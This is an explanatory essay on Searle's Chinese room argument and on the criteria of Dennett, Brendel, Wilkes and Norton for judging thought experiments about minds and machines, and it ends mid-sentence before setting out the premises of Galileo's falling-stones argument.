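# The Chinese Room Argument and How to Evaluate Thought Experiments About Machine Minds

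## The Chinese room and the claim it was meant to refute

The Chinese room is a thought experiment about computers and understanding. A thought experiment is an imagined case used to test a claim. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the American philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a locked room, answering questions in Chinese, a language he did not know, by following written rules for handling the characters. His answers would look like a native speaker's to people outside, but he would understand none of them. A computer running a program also handles symbols by rule, so Searle concluded that running a program can never by itself be enough for understanding.

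Searle (1932–2025), who taught at Berkeley, tried the example on several artificial intelligence researchers before publishing it in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the journal printed 27 commentaries with the article, followed by Searle's replies. By the mid-1990s, the psychologist Steven Pinker had counted well over a hundred articles on it, and the computer scientist Pat Hayes had defined cognitive science as the ongoing project of refuting Searle.

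Searle aimed the Chinese room argument at a view he named strong AI, which holds that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. On this view, a computer with the right program for answering questions about a story understands the story in the same sense as a person who has read it, and the program also explains how people understand stories. Searle did not object to weak AI, the more modest view that the computer is a tool for studying the mind. A psychologist does weak AI, for example, by writing a program to make a hypothesis about memory precise enough to test.

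### The scenario

Searle proposes testing a theory of mind by asking what it would be like if your own mind worked the way the theory says all minds work. So he imagines himself in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He can't read it, and he doubts that he could tell it from Japanese. A second batch comes with rules, in English, for correlating its symbols with those in the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, which tell him what Chinese symbols to hand back in response to that batch. By calling the rules "formal", Searle means only that he can identify every symbol by its shape alone.

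The people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story" and the third "questions". They call the symbols he hands back "answers" and the English rules "the program". The person following the rules, here called the operator, never learns these names and need not even know that he is taking part in a conversation.

Searle then adds a contrast case, which retellings often drop. The same people also give the operator stories and questions in English, which he answers by reading the story and thinking about the question. In time he gets so good at following the rules for Chinese, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that his Chinese answers are as good as his English ones. A reader outside the room could not tell from the answers that he doesn't know Chinese.

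The contrast between English and Chinese spares Searle from having to define understanding. The man answers equally well in both languages but can tell that he understands only one of the conversations, so whatever makes the difference does not show in the answers. Critics had already told Searle that understanding comes in kinds and degrees. He agreed, saying that he understood English well, French less well, German even less, and Chinese not at all. He needs only some clear cases, and he takes the man's Chinese to be a clear case of no understanding.

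Searle rejects the first claim of strong AI, that the programmed computer understands, more confidently than the second, that the program explains human understanding. He finds it "quite obvious" that in the room he would not understand a word of the Chinese stories. This is an intuition in the philosopher's sense, an immediate judgment about an imagined case, made before any explicit reasoning. He extends it to the machine by arguing that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks in the room. His verdict, the judgment that the thought experiment is meant to elicit, is therefore that nothing in the room understands Chinese. On the second claim, he says only that the example suggests the program is irrelevant to how he understands English, and he admits that he has not demonstrated this.

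### Schank's restaurant stories

The scripts and stories come from Roger Schank, whose group at Yale wrote programs to answer questions about short narratives. Searle illustrates the task with a man who orders a hamburger in a restaurant. It arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, readers say no, although the story doesn't include this detail. In a second version, the man is very pleased with the hamburger and leaves a large tip, and readers say yes. People infer the answer from what they know about restaurants, and Schank proposed giving a computer a representation of the same knowledge.

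The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* identifies the program that Searle had in mind as SAM, the Script Applier Mechanism. Lehnert, a member of the Yale group, described how it worked in *What Makes SAM Run?* A script is a stock sequence of events for a familiar situation. The restaurant script covers getting a table, reading a menu, ordering, eating, paying and leaving. SAM matched the sentences of a story to events in the script and joined them into a causal chain, adding the expected events that the story had skipped. In one story, John orders lobster, gets quick service, leaves a large tip and goes. The story never mentions him eating, but when asked what John ate, SAM printed "Lobster" because the script had supplied that event.

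Questions beginning with "why" used a small table of goals. Getting a menu stood one level below ordering in the table. So when someone asked why the hostess gave John a menu, the program moved up a level and printed that it was so John could order. It is a sensible answer, and a clerk with the table in front of him could have produced it without knowing what a menu is. (SAM could also print a paraphrase of a restaurant story in Chinese, so the room is closer to its model than it looks.)

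The Yale group's *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (Schank and Abelson, 1975) described SAM as "capable of using scripts to understand". Schank later explained, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that by "understand" he meant that SAM could build a linked causal chain representing what took place in the story. SAM could do that, and nothing in the Chinese room counts against it. Searle says in a note that Schank need not be committed to strong AI. He attributed the bolder claim to the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1963 that the cognition they ascribed to computers was exactly the same as that of human beings.

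Searle says that his argument does not depend on the details of Schank's programs. He applies the same reasoning to ELIZA, an early conversation program, to SHRDLU, which took typed commands about toy blocks, and to any Turing machine simulation of human mental phenomena. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, a device that reads and writes symbols by fixed rules, so the argument extends to every program that anyone could write. Searle's reason for extending it this far is that a human being could follow whatever formal rules the programmers choose without understanding anything.

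The program in Searle's room would have to do far more than SAM. Lehnert said that recognizing when something odd has happened in a story, such as smoke coming out of a wall, was far from a solved problem. Searle's program would have to do that and answer anything else a native speaker could. Nobody in 1980 had any idea what such a program would look like, and Searle does not describe it.

### The theories at stake

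Strong AI drew support from functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, regardless of what it is made of. The usual comparison is a doorstop, which can be wood or rubber as long as it holds a door open. Functionalists likewise hold that pain is whatever state injury typically causes and in turn makes a creature wince and withdraw, so an extraterrestrial without neurons could be in pain.

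Computationalism is the form of functionalism that takes the relevant causal roles to be computations. On this view, believing that John ate lobster means having a stored state that is processed in the right way, so that it helps to produce the answer "Lobster" when someone asks what he ate. If that is correct, anything that carries out the right computation has the belief, and a man with a pencil can carry out a computation. Others had pressed this point before Searle, including Ned Block, who imagined the population of China doing the work of a brain.

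Searle explains his diagnosis using a distinction from linguistics between syntax, which is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, and semantics, which is what the symbols mean. In his example, a computer given "2 plus 2 equals?" prints "4". A rule that pairs the first string with the second is enough to produce this answer, and that rule is syntax. The fact that "4" stands for the number four is semantics, which Searle says the people using the machine supply. He holds that programs have only syntax and that syntax alone never yields semantics. He later arranged these claims as premises in a formal argument, but in 1980 he relied mainly on the imagined room.

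The last technical term is intentionality, the property of being about something, as a belief can be about Paris. It has no special connection to intending. Beliefs and desires have intentionality, while Searle gives undirected anxiety as an example of a mental state that lacks it. Understanding the hamburger story involves having thoughts about a hamburger, and the operator has none when he works through the Chinese version.

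Searle's 1980 argument concerns understanding, not phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience, or what it is like to be in a state. Thirty years later Searle restated his conclusion to be about "consciousness or intentionality", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the 1980 argument does not directly support the change. A philosopher might hold that a machine could understand Chinese and feel nothing. Ruling that out requires a further premise connecting understanding with experience, which the story of the room does not contain.

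### Turing's test and Turing's paper machine

The requirement that the operator's answers pass for a native speaker's comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. People now call this the Turing test, though they usually mean a simpler version in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation.

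Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a request to add 34957 and 70764. The reply to the addition, given after a pause of about thirty seconds, is 105621, which is too low by 100. The error may be deliberate, since Turing assumes that the machine's best strategy is to answer as a man naturally would. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes.

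The operator in the room passes the Turing test in Chinese, so if Searle's verdict is right, passing is not enough for understanding. It is less clear how far this damages Turing's position. On the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, Turing offered no theory of what thought is and claimed only that a machine's success would justify us in attributing thought to it. That claim could survive the room, because good evidence can mislead in a particular case. The room more directly threatens behaviourism and functionalism. Behaviourism holds that acting intelligently is all there is to being intelligent, and functionalism holds that it is enough to produce the behaviour by the right procedure. The operator produces the behaviour and could follow any procedure a functionalist specifies, but on Searle's verdict he would still not understand Chinese.

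Turing also supplied the idea of a person doing a computer's work. "Computer" was still a job title when he wrote, and he explained the digital computer as a machine meant to do whatever a human computer could do with a book of rules and unlimited paper. The machine keeps the rules and the working in its store, while other parts carry out the operations and keep them in the right order. In Searle's room, the batches of symbols and the rules correspond to the store, and the operator does the work of the other parts. Turing adds that a digital computer with enough storage and a suitable program can mimic any other, if speed is ignored. Searle relies on the same fact when he lets one man with a rulebook stand in for every computer.

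Turing had tried the arrangement on a small scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to a 1948 report in which he described a "paper machine" for chess, a program written in ordinary language for a person to follow by hand. The person need not know how to play, or even that the strings of letters and numbers are chess moves. Such a person does not seem to be playing chess. Yet the opponent wins or loses against a series of reasonable moves, so one might say that the person and the instructions together are playing. Searle's critics immediately asked whether the same could be said about understanding Chinese.

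### What Searle does not claim

Searle uses the Chinese room to argue that nothing could think or understand solely because it runs the right program. He accepts that machines can think, since in his view brains are machines and brains think. An artificial machine could think too if it had neurons sufficiently like ours, and perhaps if it used some quite different chemistry, as the brains of Martians might. He regards that as an empirical question. He even allows that a digital computer can think, in the trivial sense that a human brain can also be described as running some program or other.

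Searle's explanation is that the brain produces intentionality through its particular causal powers, much as mammary glands produce milk, and that a program captures only the form of what the brain does. He remarks that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave them drenched, and he sees no reason to expect more from a simulation of understanding. He keeps this thesis about brains separate from his claim that programs are not sufficient for understanding. He assumes the first, while the room is meant to show the second. A reader could accept that programs are not sufficient and still doubt that biology has much to do with understanding.

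The story therefore has to support the claim about programs, which covers all possible programs, including kinds that nobody had written in 1980. Searle describes the room in a few paragraphs, without having built it or observed anyone in it, and relies on his readers to judge, as he does, that there is no understanding of Chinese inside. Does imagining this case give a reason to believe that programs cannot understand?

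## Dennett's test for an intuition pump

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) objected to the Chinese room in *The milk of human intentionality* (1980), one of the 27 commentaries on Searle's article. He called the room an "intuition pump", a phrase he coined for a device that provokes a family of intuitions through variations on a basic thought experiment. Such a device, he wrote, is typically a way to persuade others of what its maker already believes rather than an "engine of discovery". Dennett said that he loved using intuition pumps himself, but he complained that Searle got intuitions that favoured his argument by presenting the case misleadingly.

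Dennett gave two accounts of whether he meant the phrase "intuition pump" as an insult. Brockman (1996), in *Chapter 10 "Intuition Pumps"*, quotes him as saying that its first use was derogatory. In his book *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), he protested that people who took it as dismissive had misread him. The 1980 commentary partly supports both accounts, since in it Dennett attacks Searle's pump but declines to attack pumps in general.

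He changed his mind more clearly about what pumps are good for. In *Elbow Room* (1984), a book on free will, he described them as stories that direct a reader's attention to the important features of a problem and away from details that are hard to follow. He saw nothing wrong with this in principle, though he thought people often abused it, seldom on purpose. By 2013 he counted pumps among his tools for thinking and rated some excellent, some dubious and a few deceptive. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes his reason for valuing even a pump that fails to convince. A well-made pump blocks a tempting mistake if the intuition it produces is reliable, and if the intuition still seems doubtful, the story can help people notice what is wrong with its presuppositions. Dennett's 1980 description left out the possibility of learning from a pump without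 being persuaded by it.

He continued to deny that pumps are arguments. He told Big Think that they are more like Aesop's fables, stories with a moral, and that they work when the audience pounds the table and agrees that it has to be that way. His examples include Plato's cave and Descartes's evil demon. On this later usage, it is no criticism to call the Chinese room an intuition pump, and a critic has to show that it is a bad one. (Other writers kept the harsher sense, including Elke Brendel, who contrasts intuition pumps with legitimate thought experiments.)

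### Turning the knobs

Dennett's main test comes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, with whom he edited the anthology *The Mind's I* (1981). Hofstadter recommended treating a story as a tool with many settings and changing its details ("turn all the knobs") to see whether it still produces the same intuition. If changing a detail that should not matter makes the intuition disappear, that detail was probably producing it.

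Dennett demonstrates the method in Big Think's *Daniel Dennett Dissects a Bad Thought Experiment*, using a story by Greene and Cohen about neuroscience and free will. Evil scientists design a man, Mr. Puppet, for a life of crime. He is as rational as anyone else, and he kills someone when a drug deal goes wrong. Greene and Cohen expect readers to judge that he isn't really responsible. They also say the scientists' evil intent is irrelevant, so Dennett replaces the scientists with an indifferent environment and drops the phrase "by design", since such an environment has no designs. He then changes the crime to the murder of a witness to an embezzlement and renames the man Captain Autonomy. Finally, he makes the man a Harvard graduate at Lehman Brothers who pushes the witness off a high balcony. After these changes, it is no longer so clear that the man should escape blame.

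The demonstration is less controlled than it looks. Dennett makes the changes one by one but asks for a verdict only near the end, so nobody can tell which mattered. Harvard, Lehman Brothers and the name "Captain Autonomy" incline readers to blame the man, much as "Mr. Puppet" inclined them not to. One change may also be relevant to responsibility. In Dennett's summary, Mr. Puppet starts out "very much controlled", while Captain Autonomy was only likely to offend. Someone who thinks control by others removes responsibility could reasonably change their verdict at that point. But Dennett says outright that his retelling does not prove the man responsible. He claims only that supposedly optional details make a huge difference to how people judge the man, and the example supports that.

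### Simplification, realism and explanatory use

Every thought experiment leaves things out. In *The Mind's I*, Dennett and Hofstadter distinguish simplifications that merely suppress irrelevant complications from those that are the source of the intuition, and they advise mistrusting any conclusion that rests on the second kind. One can check which kind a simplification is by putting the missing detail back and judging again. Whether an omission matters depends on the question. Ignoring air resistance barely changes the calculated time for a hammer to fall from a table, but it gives the wrong answer for a feather.

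Dennett's third standard is how far a thought experiment departs from reality. He asks whether a cow's offspring would be a shark if it matched one atom for atom, and whether water would be ice if a demon made it solid at room temperature by smiling at it. He regards both questions as too silly to answer. He puts philosophers' zombies, which are physically like us but have no experience, in the same class, along with Swampman, a perfect copy of a man that forms by accident in a swamp. Defenders of such cases reply that the cases are logically possible even if the laws of nature rule them out. Dennett does not think this matters, and he offers a rule of thumb that the further a thought experiment departs from reality, the less useful it is.

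Williams and Barwich (2025), in *Science as Intuition Pump*, interpret Dennett's view of intuition in a way that helps explain the rule. On their reading, an intuition expresses a practical skill with a word, which people acquire over years of using it in a shared environment. People learned "shark" in a world where sharks have shark parents. If a story separates a shark's anatomy from its parentage, their training gives them little guidance about which one should determine whether they call the animal a shark.

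The last standard applies to intuitions that survive the others. Dennett's example is the "hard problem" of consciousness, the philosopher David Chalmers's name for the problem of why brain processes come with any experience at all. Dennett admits that he cannot prove there is no such problem, and he grants that Chalmers has a potent intuition on his side. But he says the intuition predicts nothing striking and explains nothing otherwise baffling, so he calls it "theoretically inert" and sees no reason to build a theory on it.

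None of these standards measures how persuasive a pump is. In *Quining Qualia*, an essay against the usual philosophical idea of the felt qualities of experience, Dennett opens with two pumps that he considers effective but wants readers to discard. He then uses thirteen more: four to construct a paradox, six to make the old ideas less attractive and three to introduce replacements. Using pumps against other pumps makes sense only if people can judge them by something other than their persuasiveness.

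### "Daddy is a doctor"

One of Dennett's own intuition pumps does well by these standards. Someone asks a five-year-old what her father does, and she answers, "Daddy is a doctor." In Big Think's *Who's Your Daddy?*, Dennett asks whether she really believes it. In one sense she obviously does, but she may not know that doctors need a licence, or what a quack is. The intuition is that she partly understands what she said and will understand it better as she grows up. Dennett concludes that belief comes in degrees because comprehension does. She can be completely certain that her father is a doctor without knowing enough about doctors to believe it fully.

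The child is the first detail to vary. Suppose the speaker is an adult who has visited doctors all his life but doesn't know how they qualify. He understands the sentence better than the girl does, and a lawyer who specialises in medical licensing understands it better still. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* suggests that the intuition would fail only for odd, isolated choices, such as a speaker who knows literally everything about the subject.

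Dennett himself changes the occupation to "arbitrager" and "actuary". This puts many adults in the girl's position, since they could truthfully say that a cousin is an actuary while knowing only that the job has something to do with insurance. He does the same with "Daddy". The girl may not know the difference between an adoptive father and a biological one, though she knows who her father is.

The questions can vary too. A tester might ask the girl to put the sentence in other words, or to say that her father cures sick people. She might only need to know that a doctor is not a butcher or a baker, or she might have to grasp the idea of a fake doctor. She could pass some of these tests and fail others, and choosing one as the point at which she understands completely would be arbitrary. The intuition that she understands to some degree holds under all of these changes.

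The intuition can fail if the word is simple enough. Suppose a teacher announces that "blick" means a red square. A pupil who knows what red and square mean seems to understand "this is a blick" completely. Dennett limits his claim to most concepts, so the example doesn't refute him, but it shows that the intuition depends on words that mean more than a given speaker is likely to know. A pump can pass the test even if some settings break it, as long as the failures make sense.

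Passing the test also proves less than Dennett wants. The story strongly supports his claim that the girl understands less than an adult. His further claim, that she therefore believes less fully that Daddy is a doctor, is one interpretation of this. Another philosopher could say that she fully believes something with less content, perhaps that Daddy has the job people call "doctor", and this would fit her answers equally well. The pump doesn't settle the dispute with Searle either, because he agreed in 1980 that understanding comes in degrees and put his own understanding of Chinese at zero.

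### Who decides which details matter

To turn the knobs, a critic must already know which details should not matter. But people often use a thought experiment to find out what matters, so the critic risks assuming the answer. The LessWrong essay raises a version of this worry, noting that Dennett gives ways to check that a pump is well made but says much less about which parts of a problem it should focus on.

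Sometimes the pump's author says which details don't matter. Greene and Cohen said that the scientists' intent was irrelevant, so they could not complain when Dennett removed it. An author can also imply this. Someone who claims that no program of any kind could produce understanding implies that the program's size makes no difference. Choosing knobs this way is fair because critics rely on the author's claims rather than their own theory of the mind.

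The LessWrong essay also suggests comparing how much of the range of settings produces each intuition. The idea is modelled on smoothed analysis, a method in computer science that disregards rare inputs on which a program runs very slowly if any slight change to the input would make it fast again. Likewise, an intuition that appears only at a few exact settings would count for little. The analogy is helpful but incomplete, because researchers using smoothed analysis specify what counts as a slight random change, whereas nobody has a standard way to count or weight versions of a story. A critic could therefore make a verdict look robust by inventing fifty variants that favour it.

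Williams and Barwich would give science a larger role. They attribute to Dennett an "empirical sensitivity constraint", which requires philosophers to test and revise the conditions for applying their terms in the light of current science. They point out that his 2013 book teaches readers to program a very simple computer and asks them to practise for a few hours. Readers then judge what a machine could do after seeing how simple steps, none of which involves comprehension, can together produce competent performance. Williams and Barwich conclude that intuition pumps can produce discoveries, and they present this as a step beyond Dennett. However, they quote his "engine of discovery" remark as if it came from 2013, when it comes from the 1980 commentary, so they are probably closer to his later view than they suppose.

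Research on vision shows what evidence can add. Each eye has a blind spot, but people don't notice a hole in what they see. Dennett had argued that the brain assumes "more of the same" rather than painting in the missing patch. *Back from the Drawing Board* (Dennett, 1993) discusses an experiment that Patricia Churchland and V. S. Ramachandran raised against him. Viewers looked at a field of bagel shapes, with the hole of one bagel in the blind spot, and saw that bagel as a solid disk. Dennett admitted that he could not have predicted this, because "more of the same" might have meant another bagel or more of whatever surrounded the hole. The experiment showed that the brain relied on the immediate surroundings in this case, which he could not have learned by varying a story.

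But scientists and philosophers bring their own intuitions to the evidence. Churchland and Ramachandran accused Dennett of letting his sympathy for behaviourism and engineering distort his reading of the data, though Williams and Barwich take his side. Critics also lack an agreed scientific theory of understanding, as opposed to vision, that they could use to identify which details of Searle's story are irrelevant.

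### When sensitivity to a detail is a discovery

A small change to a story sometimes changes our verdict because it changes something that matters. Dennett relied on this in a 1982 letter to The New York Review of Books. He had claimed that he understands English and his brain doesn't. Searle replied that this was as implausible as saying "I digest pizza" while denying that one's stomach and digestive tract do. Dennett changed the verb from "digest" to "enjoy". It sounds natural to say that a stomach digests pizza but wrong to say that it enjoys pizza, and no other part of a person seems to enjoy it either. He concluded that some things are true only of the whole person and that understanding is one of them.

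Dennett took sensitivity to details as a sign of a bad pump in the Mr. Puppet case, but as evidence of a real distinction in the pizza case, where the verdict depended on one word. He can defend both judgments, since "digest" and "enjoy" describe different things, while renaming a man doesn't change him. But this defence depends on knowing what the words mean and what responsibility requires. Turning the knob only shows that a detail affects the verdict, and a separate argument has to show whether it should. Searle's contrast between the English and Chinese conversations also changes one detail, and he would say it reveals the difference between understanding and not understanding.

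### Unrealistic cases in physics

Dennett foresees the objection that Galileo also departed from reality when he imagined frictionless surfaces. He replies that departures vary in size and that Galileo's was small. This reply does not adequately defend the rule as he states it, because thought experiments that depart a long way from anything that could happen have also proved very useful to physicists. Albert Einstein recalled that at sixteen he had imagined chasing a beam of light at the speed of light, which his theory later showed to be impossible. James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones by opening and closing a door.

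In the physicists' cases, people can use established theory to work out much of what would follow. Einstein could compare the light he imagined with the existing equations for electromagnetic waves, and someone who doubts Galileo can polish a surface and watch the results approach the frictionless case. So it would be better to distrust a departure, whatever its size, when it removes the knowledge people need to judge the case. This version of the rule also rules out fewer of philosophers' silly examples. A biologist who classifies animals by descent can say at once that the cow's offspring is not a shark, and that answer shows what the biologist means by "shark".

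### Intuitions, data and truth

Dennett's inertness standard applies only to intuitions, and people can disagree about what counts as one. Searle argued in a 1995 reply to Dennett in The New York Review of Books, years before Dennett called Chalmers's intuition inert, that the existence of conscious states is not a matter of intuition. He had asked readers to pinch their forearms, and he said the resulting pain was part of the data a theory has to explain. If the pain is data, its failure to predict anything is no reason to discard it. Dennett would answer that the data are people's reports and judgments about their pain, and that a theory can explain those without treating them all as true. The inertness standard therefore works only when both sides agree on what needs explaining. Searle's 1980 verdict on the room is easier to question than the pain of a pinch, because he extends it from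 what the man can tell about himself to everything else in the room.

Bookforum's *This Is Your Brain, On*, a review of the 2013 book, criticizes Dennett for paying little attention to whether thought experiments provide evidence at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996), few people object to using imagined cases to illustrate or teach, but using them to investigate reality is controversial. Dennett's standards can expose an intuition that depends on one way of telling a story, but an intuition that survives every retelling may still be false. Searle supplied a good example in the same 1995 reply. People feel that a pain in the arm is located in the physical space of the arm, and they have the same intuition about a pain in the foot, or about a burn instead of a pinch. Searle says that neurobiology has refuted this intuition.

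## Brendel's conditions for a legitimate thought experiment, and a checklist

Dennett's standards mostly test the intuition a story produces, but a critic also needs to examine what connects that intuition to the conclusion. The German philosopher Elke Brendel addressed this problem in *Intuition Pumps and the Proper Use of Thought Experiments* (2004), published in *Dialectica*. She proposed criteria for distinguishing legitimate thought experiments from bad intuition pumps, so that readers could resist the "dangerous suggestive power of misleading intuitions".

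### Experiments without new data

Brendel thinks thought experiments are a kind of experiment. In a laboratory, a researcher changes one factor, holds the others steady and sees what happens. As Lehtonen (2012) explains in *Idealization and exemplification as tools of philosophy*, Brendel holds that a thought experimenter, like a laboratory researcher, studies how one variable depends on another and relies on a background theory. But the thought experimenter collects no new data and works out the result by thinking.

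A puzzle by the Flemish mathematician Simon Stevin, one of the examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how this can succeed. A chain lies over the top of a frictionless wedge, and it is hard to tell whether it will slide to one side. Stevin added links until the chain formed a closed loop that hung below the wedge. The hanging part pulls equally on both ends, so it doesn't affect the answer. If the loop slid, it would look the same afterwards, so it would have to keep sliding forever. Perpetual motion is impossible, so the chain stays where it is. Stevin changed only the number of links, and his background theory was that perpetual motion can't happen. Someone who rejected that theory would have no reason to accept his result.

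Brendel requires the experimenter to change the data "in a planned and controlled way" (quoted in do Carmo, 2017, *Thought Experiments and Disguised Arguments*). Control means keeping track of everything else that a change might affect. Stevin's extra links could have upset the balance of the original chain, which would have invalidated his result. He can rule this out because the hanging part is symmetrical.

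Brendel also distinguishes several uses of thought experiments. Some expose a contradiction in a theory, some provide evidence for a theory, and others only illustrate an abstract position or find borderline cases of a concept. When philosophers analyse a concept, they often describe a situation and ask whether the concept applies, as Searle does when he asks whether anything in the room understands Chinese. His readers have to rely much more on their grasp of the word "understand" than Stevin's readers, who could calculate their answer from a law of physics.

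### Intuitions as ordinary knowledge

Brendel defines an intuition as a propositional attitude (a state such as believing that something is so) accompanied by a strong feeling of certainty. On her naturalistic account, people share some intuitions because they belong to the same species and have adapted to the same environment. They acquire others as members of a culture or a scientific community, and these can change as people learn more.

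Brendel says that people can learn from a case they have only imagined by rearranging what they already know, or looking at it from an unusual angle, and drawing new inferences from it. Stevin's readers already knew that nothing runs forever, but they hadn't connected this with a chain on a slope.

Certainty is part of Brendel's definition of an intuition, so it cannot separate good intuitions from bad ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a set that contains all sets. Most people find nothing wrong with the idea, because books, tables and philosophers can all be collected into sets. Logicians lost the intuition after working through the contradictions the idea leads to. Brendel still thinks that people would probably know nothing without intuitions, and that a thought experiment is sometimes the only way to find out which ones guide us. But she warns that intuitions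 can mislead people systematically, and that we may not know whether a concept applies when a story uses it in an unfamiliar way.

### Gaps that can be filled

According to Brendel, a thought experiment becomes a bad intuition pump when relevant details are unclear or its conclusion depends on hidden assumptions. Brendel calls the first fault "under-determination". The scenario can omit irrelevant details. Cooper (2005) points out in *Thought Experiments* that when Einstein imagined running alongside a beam of light, he could ignore the fact that his shoes would burn up.

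Brendel finds both faults in Twin Earth, a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. The story is set centuries ago, before anyone could tell the two apart. Oscar, on Earth, and his double on Twin Earth have the same thoughts and experiences, yet Putnam says that Oscar's word "water" refers to H₂O and his double's refers to XYZ. He concludes that what is in people's heads does not determine what their words refer to. Brendel objects that Putnam doesn't explain how the two men could be in identical mental states when the molecules in their worlds differ. A human body is more than half water, so Oscar's double would have to be made largely of something else.

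Putnam's defenders can easily fill this gap by replacing water with a substance that plays no part in the human body, such as a rare metal. The two men could then be exact copies of each other, and the intuition about their words stays the same. So a critic who finds an underspecified detail should try to supply it before rejecting the story.

Other stories leave little to fill in. Do Carmo cites Edmund Gettier's 1963 cases against the view that knowledge is justified true belief. In one, Smith has good evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. He infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is true and justified, but it doesn't seem to be knowledge. The story stays within ordinary experience, and readers have all the details they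 need to judge it.

### Wilkes on gaps that nobody can fill

The British philosopher Kathleen Wilkes thought some gaps are permanent. In *Real People* (1988), she asked philosophers "to use science fact rather than science fiction or fantasy". She mainly criticized stories about personal identity, such as those in which people split in two like amoebas. These stories often leave out the background conditions, and Wilkes said we would not know what to say if we met someone who had split.

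Cooper tries to supply the biology missing from stories about a person splitting in two. If a man splits down the middle, each half has one arm and one leg, and its organs fall out. If he splits into two small but complete people, he must first grow an extra head and more limbs. Readers of such a story must change one fact about human beings and hold the rest steady, without being told how.

Wilkes gives two reasons why this is so hard. First, scientific laws about human beings depend on one another, so changing one ability may change others unpredictably. For example, people usually see things under some description, so a full theory of perception would eventually have to include part of a theory of language. Second, "person" does not name a natural kind, which is a category, such as gold, that has its own scientific laws. A chemist can use the laws about gold to decide which details of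 a story about it are relevant. Wilkes thinks that for a concept like "person", there may be no way to decide which details are relevant, even in principle.

She also excluded any thought experiment in which a computer is a person or a known law of nature is broken. Both rules are too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that physicists can learn a lot by asking whether stars would have formed if gravity had weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. Excluding computers also settles in advance a question that philosophers use these stories to investigate. Her worry about relevance is harder to dismiss, and it applies to understanding as well as to persons, because there is no agreed scientific theory of either. Brendel's standard can address this worry without a ban, since a story is better the more fully its author specifies the relevant details.

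### Norton: thought experiments are arguments

The philosopher of science John D. Norton has a simpler explanation of how people learn from imagined cases. In *On Thought Experiments* (2004), he says that thought experiments in science are ordinary arguments in picturesque form, which start with premises, often unstated, and reach a conclusion by deduction or induction. He concludes that a good thought experiment has a structure that makes it correct and other details that can be changed freely. In Newton's thought experiment about water in a spinning bucket, for example, the bucket can be wooden or leather. Such details are the knobs that a critic should be able to turn without changing the verdict.

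Norton reasons that since thought experiments sometimes give wrong results and yet people can use them reliably, there must be some way to recognise a good one from the text alone. Logic provides such a way. In his example of a wrong result, someone cuts a long rod from a metal plate, leaving a slot of exactly the same size. The rod then flies at an angle towards the slot, far out in space. According to special relativity, a moving object gets shorter along its direction of motion, so the rod will pass through easily. But from the rod's point of view, the slot is moving and gets shorter, so the rod will not fit. The rod can't both pass and fail to pass, which seems to show, wrongly, that moving objects don't really get shorter.

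The contradiction comes from the unstated assumption that if the rod and the slot are parallel from one point of view, they are also parallel from the other. In relativity, they lie at an angle to each other from the rod's point of view, which lets the longer rod pass through the shorter slot. The assumption is hard to notice when you picture the rod in flight, but Norton can point to it once he has written out the steps.

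Brendel agrees that people can reconstruct thought experiments as arguments. If an intuition draws on what people already know, they can write down that knowledge as premises and check the inference. Norton goes further and holds that carrying out a thought experiment is the same thing as carrying out an argument. Cooper rejects this because imagining a case feels different from following an argument and may involve other kinds of thinking. In an example from David Hume, someone who has seen every shade of blue except one tries to picture the missing shade, and no list of premises seems to replace that act of imagination.

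Do Carmo objects that a thought experiment loses its persuasive force when someone turns it into an argument. His example comes from the philosopher Hubert Schwyzer. A visitor to Ruritania, an imaginary country, watches two men in elaborate clothes move chess pieces according to the rules, in front of an anxious crowd. When White checkmates Black, everyone is relieved, including the man moving Black's pieces. The men are performing an annual rite to discover the will of the gods, and a win for White means the crops will flourish. Schwyzer concludes that following the rules of chess is not enough to count as playing chess. Like the operator in Searle's room, the two men follow the rules correctly but do not seem to be doing what people normally do by following them.

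One premise in do Carmo's six-step reconstruction of this case is that chess is a competitive game. Someone who thinks the Ruritanians are playing chess for a religious purpose can now see which premise to deny. The reconstruction may be less persuasive than the original case, but it is easier to assess. Critics can therefore use reconstruction as a check even if Cooper is right that imagining is more than arguing. They should note which premises rest on what someone has imagined, because writing down such a premise doesn't give anyone a reason to believe it.

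### Galileo's falling stones

The Canadian philosopher James Robert Brown thinks that a few thought experiments do more than any argument from experience could. His favourite is Galileo's, from *Two New Sciences* (1638). Galileo attributes to Aristotle the view that heavier bodies fall faster, in proportion to their weight, and his spokesman, Salviati, promises to refute it "without further experiment". Salviati imagines tying together a large stone that falls at a speed of eight and a small one that falls at four. The slower stone should hold back the faster one, so the pair should fall at less than eight. But the pair is heavier than the large stone alone, so on Aristotle's view it should fall at more than eight, and at twelve if speed is strictly proportional to weight.

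Schrenk (2004), in *Galileo vs. Aristotle on Free Falling Bodies*, writes out the premises. In slightly simplified form, where S(w) is the speed of a body of weight w, they are:

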